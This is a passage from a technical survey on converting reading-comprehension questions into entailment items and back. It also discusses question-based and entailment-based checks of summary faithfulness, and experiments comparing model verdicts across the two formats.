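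The other kind occurs with long questions. One item began by stating that Theodore Roosevelt formed the Progressive Party after losing the Republican nomination, then asked what else people called the party. The rewriter copied the opening statement and left out the answer. Every candidate answer would produce the same hypothesis, so no entailment model could tell the answers apart.

School exam questions are much harder to convert. Mishra and colleagues converted the RACE questions that were not already gap-filling items, using the rules of Demszky and colleagues with some additions. They then examined 328 questions on which a model given the converted items disagreed with a model given the originals. About half of these had unnatural or incoherent hypotheses. Bad conversions are probably overrepresented among disagreements, so the share in the whole dataset may be lower. The model trained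 on converted items was also slightly more accurate overall.

Some of the garbling consists of grammatical errors. *What's the best title of the passage?* with the option "Blame! Blame!" became "The best title of the passage's blame", because the rules were written for a separate "is", not a contraction. A question about how suburban commuters travel to and from Copenhagen had a whole sentence as its option, and the rules inserted it after the first preposition, producing "travel to about one third of the suburban commuters travel by bike". A better rewriter could repair both, but a corrected sentence such as *The best title of the passage is "Blame! Blame!"* would still be a claim about the text, which the text itself does not entail.

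When a question has the form *Which of the following is true?*, the options are already statements, so the correct conversion discards the question and uses the option alone as the hypothesis. Inserting an option into the question gave the ungrammatical "The reading scores among older children have improved is TRUE".

If a question asks which statement is *not* true, discarding the question produces wrong labels. Suppose the passage supports options A, B and C and rules out D, so the answer key marks D as correct. A converter that ignored the "not" would label D as entailed and the other three as not entailed, and all four labels would be wrong. Questions about which statements are or are not true make up about 6% of the questions that Mishra and colleagues converted. The original rules mishandled them, so the researchers wrote new rules.

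The converter can keep D as the hypothesis and reverse the label, or change the hypothesis to *It is not true that D*, but these repairs are not equivalent. For example, the options about Mara might be that she missed a train, took the 8:40, travelled by rail and was late for work. A careless test writer might expect the last as the answer to *Which is not true?*, because it is the only one the passage does not support. Reversing the label correctly marks *Mara was late for work* as not entailed. But the passage never mentions work, so it does not entail *It is not true that Mara was late for work* either. The second repair is safe only if the passage rules the option out.

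One way to catch such errors automatically is to reverse the conversion and compare the result with the original. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes this check for a related conversion, from English sentences into logical formulas. A set of rules translates each formula back into English, and a program measures how similar the result is to the original sentence. In one example, a formula left out the thing acted upon, a building, and the building was also missing from the sentence translated back into English.

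For comprehension items, the same check would turn the hypothesis back into a question. It should catch the error about the vice president, because the returned question would be about who holds the office, not how old the holder is. A lost "not" would be harder to catch. The check uses cosine similarity to compare numerical representations of whole sentences, and two long sentences that differ in one short word can have very similar representations. Checking whether the original and the returned question's answer sentence entail each other would be stricter, but it would use the same ability that the converted items are supposed to measure.

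### Why the method gives two labels

Even a perfectly written answer sentence needs a label. As the Mara passage shows, a converter can't assume that a wrong answer always produces a contradicted hypothesis, or that an unanswerable question always produces a neutral one.

A wrong answer to a comprehension question can become a neutral entailment item. For example, the question *What did Mara do after missing the train?* might have the options "took the next one" and "phoned her office". The second is wrong because the passage doesn't mention a phone call. But the hypothesis made from it, *Mara phoned her office after missing the train*, is neutral because the passage doesn't rule it out. She could have phoned while she waited.

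When a passage does not answer a question, the label depends on the candidate answer and can be neutral or contradiction. For example, the passage does not answer *When did Mara reach her destination?* If a system answers "9:20", the hypothesis is *Mara reached her destination at 9:20*, which is neutral. If it answers "8:15", the passage contradicts the hypothesis because her train did not leave until 8:40, assuming that both describe the same morning.

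Like Demszky and colleagues, the Answer Validation Exercise used a single label for contradicted and neutral items. Under its later rules, systems had to reject an answer if it was incorrect or if there was not enough evidence for it. To recover all three labels, a person or an entailment model has to read each converted pair. *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) applies three-label entailment models to reformulated answers. It also cautions that even three labels may not capture every relation that matters when verifying an answer. Partial support could be a fourth label.

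Merging the labels still leaves the problem of finding non-entailed items. Of the five datasets that Demszky and colleagues converted, only MovieQA and RACE are multiple-choice and therefore include wrong answers. The other three, SQuAD, NewsQA and QAMR, contribute about 300,000 questions with only right answers. One solution is to use answers from real question-answering systems. UNED built a Spanish collection this way from answers submitted to CLEF between 2003 and 2005. It has 2,804 pairs from 635 questions, and the text entails the hypothesis in only 24% of them. A program that always answered "not entailed" would be right 76% of the time, so the organisers proposed to score programs on how well they detect the entailed pairs.

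Chen and colleagues also used a system's predictions, labelling a hypothesis as entailed if the prediction matched the answer key and as not entailed otherwise. Gaps or errors in the key can therefore produce wrong labels. For example, "Branson" and "Branson, Missouri" are both acceptable answers to the question of which Missouri town calls itself the Live Music Show Capital, but a key that lists only one can count the other as wrong. In 80 of the 300 disagreements they examined, the entailment model accepted an answer that the key rejected. They attributed 49 of those to a shifted span or to an incomplete or mistaken key, rather than to the model's judgement.

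### When a right answer is not entailed

The other half of the rule, that right answers give entailed hypotheses, holds only if the passage supports the answer. This is a reasonable assumption for SQuAD, because people wrote the questions while looking at the passage. In TriviaQA, the questions came first and the supporting texts came from a search. One question in the sample asks who developed the central processing unit, and the accepted answer is John von Neumann. The text does not entail this answer, because it says that von Neumann distributed a report on a computer called the EDVAC and does not mention a central processing unit.

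Chen and colleagues found this mismatch in 42 of the 100 disagreements they examined from TriviaQA and 23 of the 100 from Natural Questions, but in only 2 of the 100 from SQuAD 2.0. They argue that the entailment model was right to reject such answers. If so, the two formats test different things. A correct answer is enough for the comprehension item, however the reader arrived at it, but the entailment item also requires the text to justify that answer.

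Shortening the premise can also remove information that the hypothesis depends on. Most entailment datasets have premises about a sentence long. To use models trained on them, Chen and colleagues cut each passage down to the sentence containing the answer. A second model then rewrote that sentence to make sense alone, for example by changing "The series" to "The series The Good Place". The rewriting failed in 11 of the 300 cases. One premise began "The work" without naming *The Art of War*, so it no longer supported the hypothesis that Sun Tzu wrote *The Art of War*. In another 31 cases, the missing information was elsewhere in the passage, and the rewriting was not designed to add it.

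The labels in SciTail, a dataset built from school science questions, come from crowdworkers rather than the answer key. Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018), in *SCITAIL*, started with multiple-choice questions that had no passage. They rewrote each question by hand as a gap-filling statement and inserted the correct answer. A question about how stems carry water became the hypothesis *Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes*. A search program then retrieved up to 40 sentences for each hypothesis, mostly from a large collection of web pages, and crowdworkers judged whether each sentence supported it fully, partly or not at all. A sentence about water moving through "thin, hollow tubes" in the wood of a tree counts as full support. Instructions for putting a cut stem into tubing in a pan of water share several words with the hypothesis but do not support it.

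Five workers judged each sentence, and the researchers kept a judgement only if at least four agreed. About 43% of the 3,234 questions had no supporting sentence. Even for the remaining 1,834, only 16.6% of the retrieved sentences fully supported the correct answer, so about five labels in six would have been unwarranted if the researchers had labelled every sentence as entailing it. The assumption about wrong answers was much more accurate. When Khot and colleagues checked retrieved sentences against wrong options, 88% gave no support, 4% gave partial support, and 8% contradicted the statement or belonged to a faulty question.

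The finished dataset has 10,101 entailed and 16,925 neutral items. Khot and colleagues had planned a third label for contradiction, but dropped it after a trial run because very few of the retrieved sentences were contradictions. They also discarded 33,792 sentences, more than they kept, that gave partial support or that the workers disagreed about. As with the first PASCAL dataset, the labels are reliable partly because the dataset leaves out cases on which readers are unsure.

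### Leaving the question as it is

Keeping the question's original wording avoids the errors that rewriting it can introduce. *Improving JEV Entailment Reranking with Span Readouts and Selective Adaptation* (2026) uses this approach for two multiple-choice datasets. For CommonsenseQA, whose questions come without a passage, the premise is the question and each hypothesis has the form "The correct answer is: [candidate]". For SocialIQA, the premise is a short context followed by the question, and each hypothesis is an option in quotation marks. The program then picks the option with the highest probability of entailment.

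A fixed template avoids preposition errors. But the hypothesis *The correct answer is: 8:40*, like "a answers q", still requires the model to work out what the question means. Agreement between this version and the original item would therefore be weaker evidence that entailment and comprehension are the same.

QNLI, one of the tests in the GLUE collection, drops the candidate answer as well. Wang, Singh and colleagues (*GLUE*, 2018) made it from SQuAD by pairing each question with each sentence of its paragraph and removing pairs with few words in common. The program must decide whether the sentence contains the answer to the question. In Mara's example, the program would be given *When did Mara's train leave?* and the sentence about the 8:10 and the 8:40, and the correct label would be "entailment".

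*Human vs. Muppet* (2019), a study of how well people do on GLUE, calls QNLI "an answer sentence selection task", which is more accurate than calling it entailment in the sense of the other datasets. A question is neither true nor false, so no text can entail it. The program also doesn't have to work out what the answer is. The label would be the same if the sentence had said that Mara took the noon train. GLUE still lists QNLI under inference, next to MultiNLI and a small set of Winograd pronoun puzzles recast as entailment. A high average on GLUE's inference tests therefore partly reflects performance on reworked comprehension questions, so a correlation between that average and SQuAD scores would be unsurprising.

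Wang and colleagues replaced the first version of GLUE's QNLI in January 2019 because a flaw let programs solve an easier task than the intended one. They do not name the easier task in their footnote about the flaw, but results from Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, suggest that it was ranking. The program in that paper compared the candidate sentences for a question and picked the one most likely to contain the answer, assuming that exactly one did, rather than judging each pair separately.

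Suppose the first of two sentences contains the answer to a question and the second doesn't. A program gives the first a 40% chance of containing the answer and the second 30%. If it judges each sentence separately, it answers "no" to both because each chance is below 50%, and it gets the first wrong. If it is told that exactly one sentence contains the answer, it picks the first and gets both right without being any better at reading.

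On the first version of QNLI, a ranking program built on the language model BERT scored 96.1%, while BERT itself, judging each pair separately, scored 90.5%. Liu and colleagues also trained the program on several tasks at once. Trained this way, it scored 97.4% on the first version and 92.9% on the second, where BERT scored 92.4%, so its lead over BERT shrank from 6.9 points to 0.5. BERT did slightly better on the second version than on the first, so it is unlikely that the new items were simply harder.

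## How is an entailment item turned into a comprehension question?

Turning an entailment item into a comprehension item requires adding a question. The simplest way is to keep the hypothesis unchanged and ask the reader for the label. The hypothesis can also be rewritten as a yes-or-no question, or a phrase can be removed from it for the reader to find in the premise. The more the hypothesis changes, the more the result looks like an ordinary comprehension item, and the harder it is to recover the label from the answer.

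### Asking for the label

Zhang and colleagues suggest offering the three labels as answer options. This keeps the whole item, including every label, but the reader is still taking an entailment test.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Unifying Question Answering, Text Classification, and Regression via Span Extraction*, adapted the idea to programs that can answer only by marking words in a passage. They added the labels to the end of the passage and put the hypothesis in place of the question. The passage about Mara would then read *Mara missed the 8:10 train and took the next one, at 8:40. entailment, contradiction, or neutral?* As with a SQuAD question, the program scores every word as a possible first word of the answer and as a possible last word. Here it should mark the word "entailment". It could mark "8:10" instead, but it is trained to choose among the labels.

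This version of BERT labelled 86.4% of MultiNLI pairs correctly, against 86.2% for BERT with an ordinary three-way classifier. On RTE, a much smaller entailment test in GLUE, it scored 69.8%, against 70.0% for the ordinary classifier. Moving the premise out of the passage to join the hypothesis had a slightly larger effect, lowering a smaller BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.7% to 83.2%.

Turning an entailment item into a comprehension question takes almost no work, but this is weak evidence that the two tasks are alike, because Keskar and colleagues used the same method to classify film reviews and to rate the similarity of two sentences.

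A year earlier, *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) had posed ten tasks, collectively called decaNLP, as questions about a text. In its format, the Mara sentence is the text and the question is *Hypothesis: Mara travelled on the 8:40. Entailment, neutral, or contradiction?* The program writes the answer word by word, copying each word from the text or the question or taking it from a fixed vocabulary. Only the hypothesis in the question changes from item to item.

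A program can fail a converted item because it has trouble producing the answer rather than because it has misread the text. The simplest program McCann and colleagues tested, trained only on MultiNLI, was 67.5% accurate. A more elaborate program, which read the text and the question separately, was better at SQuAD but scored only 34.7% on MultiNLI, about what guessing would give. They traced the failure to copying, because the labels were in the question and the program could copy only from the text. When they let it copy from the question as well, it scored 72.8%.

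After training on all ten tasks, the program labelled 62% of SNLI pairs correctly without having trained on SNLI. This is well above the 33% expected from guessing, but one of the ten tasks was MultiNLI, another entailment dataset, so the program may simply have applied what it learned there.

### Asking whether the hypothesis is true

Rewriting the hypothesis as a yes-or-no question, such as *Did Mara travel on the 8:40?*, changes its wording but keeps its content. The answer "yes" corresponds to "entailed" and "no" to "contradicted".

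Neutral hypotheses, such as *Mara was late for work*, need a third answer, like "maybe" or "the passage doesn't say". A test with only two answers, such as BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions from web searches, can't represent them. The converter could instead ask *Does the passage show that Mara was late for work?* The answer is then "no", but it would also be "no" for a contradicted hypothesis, so the neutral and contradiction labels merge into one.

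Negative hypotheses cause a smaller problem. The passage entails *Mara did not take the 8:10*, but many people would answer "no" to *Did Mara not take the 8:10?*, meaning that she didn't. A converter that maps "no" to contradicted would assign the wrong label. It is safer to ask *Did Mara take the 8:10?* and swap the labels for "yes" and "no".

### Asking about one part of the hypothesis

A "who" or "when" question changes the task much more, because the reader no longer sees the whole hypothesis. The converter removes a phrase from the hypothesis and writes a question that the phrase would answer. The reader answers from the premise, and the converter compares that answer with the removed phrase.

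| Hypothesis | Removed phrase | Question | Answer from the premise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mara travelled on the 8:40* (entailed) | the 8:40 | Which train did Mara travel on? | the 8:40 | Match |
| *Mara travelled on the 8:40* (entailed) | Mara | Who travelled on the 8:40? | Mara | Match |
| *Mara travelled on the 8:10* (contradicted) | the 8:10 | Which train did Mara travel on? | the 8:40 | Mismatch |
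| *Mara travelled on the 8:10* (contradicted) | Mara | Who travelled on the 8:10? | none | No answer |
| *Mara was late for work* (neutral) | work | What was Mara late for? | the 8:10 train | Mismatch |
| *Mara was late for work* (neutral) | Mara | Who was late for work? | none | No answer |

The contradicted and the neutral hypothesis each produce one mismatch and one missing answer, so the results separate entailed from not entailed but don't distinguish contradicted from neutral.

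One hypothesis also yields several questions, each testing part of it, so the converter needs a rule for combining their scores. If it averages them, one false detail in a long hypothesis barely lowers the result. If it takes the lowest, one badly written question is enough to reject a true hypothesis.

Comparing the answers can itself require a judgement of entailment. If "a train" is removed from the hypothesis *Mara took a train*, the question is *What did Mara take?* The answer is "the 8:40", which shares no words with "a train" but supports it. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking generated text, describes a question-based method called Q² that uses an entailment model for this step, with the answer found in the source as the premise and the removed phrase as the hypothesis. Q² therefore replaces one judgement about a whole statement with several about short phrases.

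### Checking summaries with questions

Researchers use this kind of conversion to check summaries, because programs that summarise text sometimes add facts or get them wrong. A summary is faithful only if the source entails everything in it. An entailment-based check tests this directly, with the source as premise and the summary as hypothesis. A question-based check turns the summary into questions and answers them from the source, which *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes as a reading comprehension task. Both methods are meant to reproduce the same human verdicts on the same texts, so their scores are directly comparable.

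*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the two methods with the source "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary "The Knicks beat the Bucks." The entailment-based check estimates how strongly each source sentence supports the summary and keeps the higher score, 0.08. The question-based check uses the question *Who did the Knicks beat?*, gets "the Rockets" from the source, and scores its similarity to "the Bucks" at 0.20. Both scores are rightly low, but the 0.08 oddly comes from the sentence about the fans. The entailment-based check counts only support, so it ignores the estimated 0.90 probability that the first sentence contradicts the summary.

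QAFactEval, their question-based method, has four steps:

1. A program picks out the noun phrases in the summary, such as "the Bucks".
2. A language model writes a question for each phrase. If a question-answering program can't answer the question from the summary itself, the method discards it as faulty.
3. The question-answering program tries to answer the remaining questions from the source.
4. Another model scores how well each answer matches the original phrase. A question that the source doesn't answer scores zero. The average over all questions is the score of the summary.

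The model that writes the questions learned to do so from the answer sentences of Demszky and colleagues, used in reverse.

To find out which steps mattered, Fabbri and colleagues replaced one component at a time. The full method scored 77.5 on their development data. Asking only about names, of which there were about three per summary, lowered the score to 66.4. Using the weakest question-writing program lowered it to 67.0, and requiring answers to match word for word lowered it to 68.4. Replacing the question-answering program never lowered the score by more than 1.8 points. Question answering is the step most like an ordinary comprehension test, yet changing it made the least difference, at least among the programs they tried.

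Their main test was SummaC, a benchmark of six datasets of news summaries that people had judged for faithfulness. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries a method accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50. The table compares QAFactEval with the best entailment-based method, which uses a model trained on MultiNLI, and with a combination of the two.

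| Dataset | Entailment | Questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGS | 67.6 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| XSF | 61.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Polytope | 77.3 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| FactCC | 89.8 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| SummEval | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| FRANK | 79.6 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Average | 75.7 | 77.8 | 79.5 |

How a check was built mattered much more than whether it used questions or entailment. QAFactEval's lead of 2.1 points is small compared with the differences within each approach. An earlier question-based method, QuestEval, averaged 68.2, and the weakest entailment-based method averaged 65.4.

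The combined method feeds the question scores and the output of another entailment-based check into a small model that learns to weight them. It averaged 78.3 after training on artificial errors and 79.5 after further tuning on human judgements for each dataset. It beat both methods in the table on only three of the six datasets. The gain does not seem to come from the tuning alone, because tuning either approach separately on human judgements did not help.

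### Finding the error

Because each question concerns one phrase, a question-based check should also show which part of a summary is wrong. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tested this on summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. It compared QAFactEval and QuestEval with a trivial method that flags any content word missing from the source.

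The trivial method was best at finding the wrong phrases, with F1 scores of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.64 on three sets of summaries, while QAFactEval scored 0.21, 0.13 and 0.49. These scores count only phrases that both question-based methods had tested. The question-based methods also generate no questions about verbs or prepositions, although about a quarter of the words that people had marked as wrong were outside names and noun phrases.

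A method can do well on whole summaries and badly on phrases mainly because its questions repeat errors from the summary. Suppose the summary of the Mara sentence is *Mara took the 8:40 to Leeds*. The source supports "the 8:40" but does not mention Leeds. To test "the 8:40", the method might generate the question *Which train did Mara take to Leeds?* This can't be answered from the source, so the method wrongly flags "the 8:40". Its verdict on the whole summary is still right, because the summary does contain an error.

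Questions generated from an unfaithful summary often inherit its errors. In one set of single-sentence news summaries, 93% of the questions that QAFactEval generated from unfaithful summaries contained information missing from the source. In a set of longer summaries, it recognized 93% of the correct phrases as correct when the question had no inherited error, but only 65% when the question contained an invented detail.

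Shorter questions inherit fewer errors but can be ambiguous. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, a summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question *Where was there heavy rain?* has only one answer in the summary, but the source also mentions rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. If a program answers with those two counties, its answer is reasonable, but the method will flag "Cambridgeshire" as an error.

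To see whether better questions would help, the researchers wrote 2,186 questions by hand, ranging from the shortest clear wording to the longest reasonable one. These questions were no better than the automatic ones for finding errors, whether they were short, intermediate or long. Performance improved significantly only when the researchers picked the best question for each phrase after the fact, which requires knowing where the errors are.

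Kamoi and colleagues conclude that designers should favour entailment-based methods. They argue that long questions work best for judging whole summaries because a question containing nearly everything in a sentence amounts to "a weak form of entailment evaluation". For example, *Which train did Mara take to Leeds?* has an answer only if the source supports almost all of *Mara took the 8:40 to Leeds*.

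A result from Fabbri and colleagues supports this. When they ignored the content of the answers and scored only whether the source answered each question, the method still reached 73.3 on the development data, compared with 77.5 for the full version. That is about 85% of the full version's lead over guessing. But a comprehension program that had learned to recognise unanswerable questions decided whether each question had an answer, so the result is also evidence that training on comprehension questions can produce a program that judges entailment fairly well.

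The recommendation is less well supported. An entailment-based method that checks each grammatical link between words was better than QAFactEval at finding errors on all three sets, but it had been trained on human error labels for the same kind of news summary. The trivial method also beat QAFactEval on one set.

### Smaller questions

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, keep the questions but stop them from inheriting errors. Each question concerns a single relation between a verb or noun and one of its participants, and replaces everything else with "someone" or "something". *Mara took the 8:40 to Leeds* would give roughly these pairs:

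- Who took something? Mara. (supported)
- What did someone take? The 8:40. (supported)
- Where did someone take something? To Leeds. (not supported)

Leeds now appears in only one pair, so the method can flag it without flagging the train. A sentence yields 6.3 such pairs on average. For 27% of the verbs and nouns in the data, the source supported some pairs but not others, which a single verdict would hide. Human judgements were also more consistent. On news summaries, the agreement score was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It had been 0.35 when annotators of the same collection marked wrong words directly.

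In this method, the program receives each question together with its answer and judges whether the source entails the pair. Contradicted and neutral pairs both count as "not supported". The program no longer has to answer the question, so this is an entailment test with question-answer pairs as hypotheses.

The question form may still help. Cattan and colleagues had a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, rewrite the question-answer pairs as statements, such as *John ate something* for *Who ate something? John*. A larger version of Gemma then judged the statements less accurately than the original pairs, by 3.3 to 6.3 points. The researchers suggest that words like "who" and "where" make the relation clearer, but the small model's rewriting mistakes could also have lowered accuracy.

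### Different abilities or different errors

Fabbri et al. and *TRUE* both call question-based and entailment-based checks complementary, because combining them works better than using either alone. This may be because answering questions and judging entailment require different abilities, or because both checks measure the same thing imperfectly and make different mistakes. The gain must come from their errors, because perfect versions of the two checks would always agree.

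*TRUE* covers 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and factual claims. A check's score is the chance, in per cent, that it ranks a random faithful text above a random unfaithful one. An entailment model averaged 81.5 and Q² averaged 80.7. Averaging their outputs with those of a third check raised the score to 86.0, but the third check was also based on entailment, so some of the gain may have come from combining two entailment models.

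*TRUE* also examined 100 texts that the combined score classified correctly although at least one check had failed. In 47 cases, a single check had failed by a narrow margin. Averaging fixes such near misses even if all the checks measure the same ability, because it reduces random error. In another 36 cases, a single check was far off, which is better evidence that the checks differ systematically.

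Some of these differences come from how the checks divide up a text. One dialogue reply correctly said that therapy and exercise can help some patients, then added "so I'm going to try that for now". The entailment-based checks rejected it, probably because of the personal remark. Another text, a summary, said that a French politician's wife was accused of working illegally, when she was accused of being paid for fake work. Q² gave the summary a high score because most of its questions had the same answer in the source and the summary. Neither mistake suggests that questions and entailment require different kinds of reading.

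The present evidence favors different errors over different abilities as the explanation. Evidence for different abilities would have to show that adding a question-based check to an entailment-based one improves results more than adding a second, equally accurate entailment-based check.

The two approaches agree closely about which language models are more faithful overall, but agreement about averages is weak evidence that two checks require the same reading. In *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) had twelve models turn structured data, such as tables, into text, and scored the results with QAFactEval and an entailment-based check. Both checks ranked the models identically on WebNLG, one of the five datasets. The rank correlation, calculated from their scores, is above 0.9 on three other datasets and 0.74 on the fifth (1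 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). But even a crude check that only compares names in the texts produces almost the same order on WebNLG, with a correlation of 0.98.

### Checks with newer models

In the comparisons from 2021 and 2022, question-based checks needed separate models to write questions, answer them and compare the answers. A single large language model can now do all three. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), one model writes the questions and answers them from both the summary and the source. To test the method's reliability, the model also writes an answer key along with the questions, and its later answers from the summary should match that key. Any mismatch comes from the questioning process, not from an error in the summary.

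Large language models can also find errors without using either format. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) has them list and describe each error in a text. For the Leeds summary, the output could be "the source gives no destination", which identifies the faulty detail without a question and shows that the source omits it rather than contradicting it. A single verdict on the summary provides neither piece of information.

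Smaller models remain attractive because they need little computation, but they still perform poorly on long texts. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) compares lightweight checks, including entailment models, and finds none usable on summaries in a single pass. The entailment model receives only a shortened source, so it misses summaries with one altered fact when the relevant passage has been cut off. Splitting the source into chunks and checking the summary sentence by sentence worked best but took about twenty times the computation.

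## Does a model give the same verdict on the same content in both formats?

Converting items between formats lets researchers give a model the same content in both and compare its verdicts. Even a perfectly consistent model can score differently on the two, because multiple-choice questions require it to pick the best option, while entailment items require it to judge whether a single statement has enough support.

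### Choosing and judging

Suppose a question has four options, and a model estimates how likely the passage is to entail each answer sentence. It gives 0.40 to the right one and 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 to the others. If it has to choose one, it picks the right option. If it judges each sentence separately and accepts only those above 0.5, it rejects all four, including the right one. The verdicts differ because the two formats use different rules to turn the same estimates into answers.

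A model can also judge the right statement correctly and still choose wrongly, as the second row of this table shows.

| Model | Estimate for the right option | Estimates for the wrong options | Chooses correctly? | Correct entailment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| Overconfident | 0.70 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 | No | 3 of 4 |
| Always answers "not entailed" | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | One time in four, by guessing | 3 of 4 |

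All three models label 75% of the entailment items correctly, although one of them doesn't read the passage. On converted four-option questions, an entailment score of 75% is no better than labeling every item "not entailed", while a comprehension score of 75% on the same questions is far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Balanced accuracy, the score used to compare the summary checks, doesn't solve the problem. The cautious model scores 50%, the same as the model that never reads. The overconfident model scores 83% because it accepts the right statement and rejects two of the three wrong ones, but it is the only one of the three models that is certain to choose the wrong option.

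Small error rates on single statements also add up over a whole question. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four of a question's statements right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Suppose it chooses an option by guessing among the statements it accepted, or among all four if it accepted none. It then picks the right option about 79% of the time. The same model can score 90%, 79% or 66%, depending on whether the score counts single verdicts, chosen options or questions with all four verdicts right. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misreads a passage will probably misjudge several options at once. If all its errors fell on the same tenth of the questions, it would get all four statements right 90% of the time.

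### The same exam questions in two wordings

One way to avoid these differences is to keep the four answer options and change only their wording. Mishra and colleagues did this with the RACE questions that are not gap-filling items. They trained one copy of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, on passages followed by a question and an option, as in *When did Mara's train leave? 8:40*. They trained another copy on passages followed by a statement, as in *Mara's train left at 8:40*. The copy trained on statements answered 82.09% of the test questions correctly, compared with 79.84% for the other copy.

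Their verdicts differed more than these scores suggest. On 328 of the 2,496 questions in a separate validation set (13%), only one of the copies was right. The copy trained on statements was right on 192 of these and the other copy on 136, a net difference of 56 questions, or only 2.2% of the set.

If each of the 328 questions had been a coin toss, a split this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The split is therefore probably not due to which questions happened to be on the test, but it could be due to chance in training. Training involves random choices, so two copies of a model trained on identical wording would also disagree on some questions. Mishra and colleagues don't report a comparison of two such copies, so it is unclear how much of the 13% comes from the wording.

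The badly converted questions, about half of the 328, raise further doubt. Their garbled hypotheses should have put the copy trained on statements at a disadvantage, but it still won slightly more of them, 83 against 70. Perhaps both copies relied mainly on the words in the options and little on how the question and option fitted together, though the 13-question difference could also be chance. On the 175 properly converted questions, the copy trained on statements led more clearly, 109 to 66.

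Mishra and colleagues also sorted the questions into overlapping types by searching for particular words or punctuation.

| Type | How they identified it | Share of questions | Joined text (%) | Statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea | "mainly", "title", "purpose" or "topic" in the question | 12% | 84.19 | 84.83 |
| Negation | "not", "except" or "which of the following is wrong" in the question | 6% | 80.86 | 77.77 |
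| Dialogue | More than ten quotation marks in the passage | 12% | 80.65 | 83.60 |
| Arithmetic | "how many", "how old" or "how much" in the question | 3% | 45.00 | 55.00 |
| Deduction | "true" in the question | 4% | 81.91 | 88.29 |

About 150 of the roughly 2,500 questions (six per cent) involve negation, so the advantage of joined text there is only about five questions. The advantage of statements on deduction is about six. Both differences have plausible explanations. Joining the texts keeps a "not" that rewriting can lose. When a question asks which statement is true, putting the question in front of the option adds only clutter.

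The same kind of model scored 85.78% on all of RACE with joined text. Mishra and colleagues attribute this higher score to the gap-filling items, because most have the gap at the end and joining the question and the option produces something close to a statement. That fits their view that natural wording helps. But the whole dataset also has many more training questions, and gap-filling questions may be easier.

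### Logic questions in two versions

The RACE experiment doesn't show what happens when a model has to judge statements one at a time. LogiQA 2.0, a dataset of logic questions from China's civil service examination, seems well suited to testing this because it has both a multiple-choice version and an entailment version. In *LogiQA2.0*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) say they made the entailment version from the multiple-choice one, following the approach of Demszky and colleagues.

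The two versions therefore share a source, but matching individual items is difficult. In the dataset's published sample records, the multiple-choice item has an identification number but the entailment item doesn't, so a researcher comparing verdicts on the same content would have to match items by their text.

Some questions also have no simple counterpart in the entailment format. In the sample multiple-choice item, the passage argues that medieval Arab poets were not interested in Aristotle's theory of poetry, since anyone interested in it would want to read Homer, and nobody had translated Homer into Arabic. The question is which option, if true, would strongly support this argument. The passage does not entail the correct answer, which is that some medieval Arab translators had manuscripts of Homer's poems. The option supports the passage, whereas in an entailment item the passage has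 to support the option. An accurate conversion would have to leave the question out or move the option into the premise.

The sample entailment item works better. Its premises describe three Cantonese people, one Beijinger and three northerners at a software company, where four people only develop software and two only sell products. The hypothesis is that there are between seven and twelve people. The correct label is "not entailed", because a Beijinger is also a northerner, so there could be as few as six people.

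Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, tested two small language models on both versions, telling them to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Entailment (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 48.8 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 52.6 | 51.8 |

The nearly equal scores reflect different levels of performance, because guessing would give about 50% on the entailment version, which has two labels, but only 25% on the multiple-choice version. Llama's multiple-choice score is 32% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while its entailment score is only 4% of the way. For Phi, the figures are 36% and 5%. With 500 items, chance alone typically moves a score by a little over two points, so neither model's entailment score is clearly better than guessing.

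The experiment doesn't show that these models can solve logic questions but can't recognise what follows from a text, because Fang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 items from each version, and any overlap between the samples is accidental. They also counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to finish within a fixed length, which could push a score below chance. And the models may have had useful estimates of each statement's likelihood but a badly placed threshold, like the cautious model above.

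Fang and colleagues' main experiment provides modest evidence that models use some of the same processing for the entailment and multiple-choice versions. The researchers compared a model's internal activity when it processed the same proof in English and in logical symbols, and identified the component that the two had in common. They used artificial proofs, with premises such as "All flurps are red". Amplifying this component while Llama worked on LogiQA 2.0 raised its score by 4.4 points on entailment and 3.0 on multiple choice. Phi gained 3.6 and 2.6 points. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, the same change barely affected Llama's accuracy, which went from 65.2% to 65.0%. The gains therefore seem to occur in both formats and to be specific to logical reasoning. But they are small, at 13 to 22 questions out of 500, and the researchers tuned the strength of the amplification separately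 for each format.

### Pronouns as entailment

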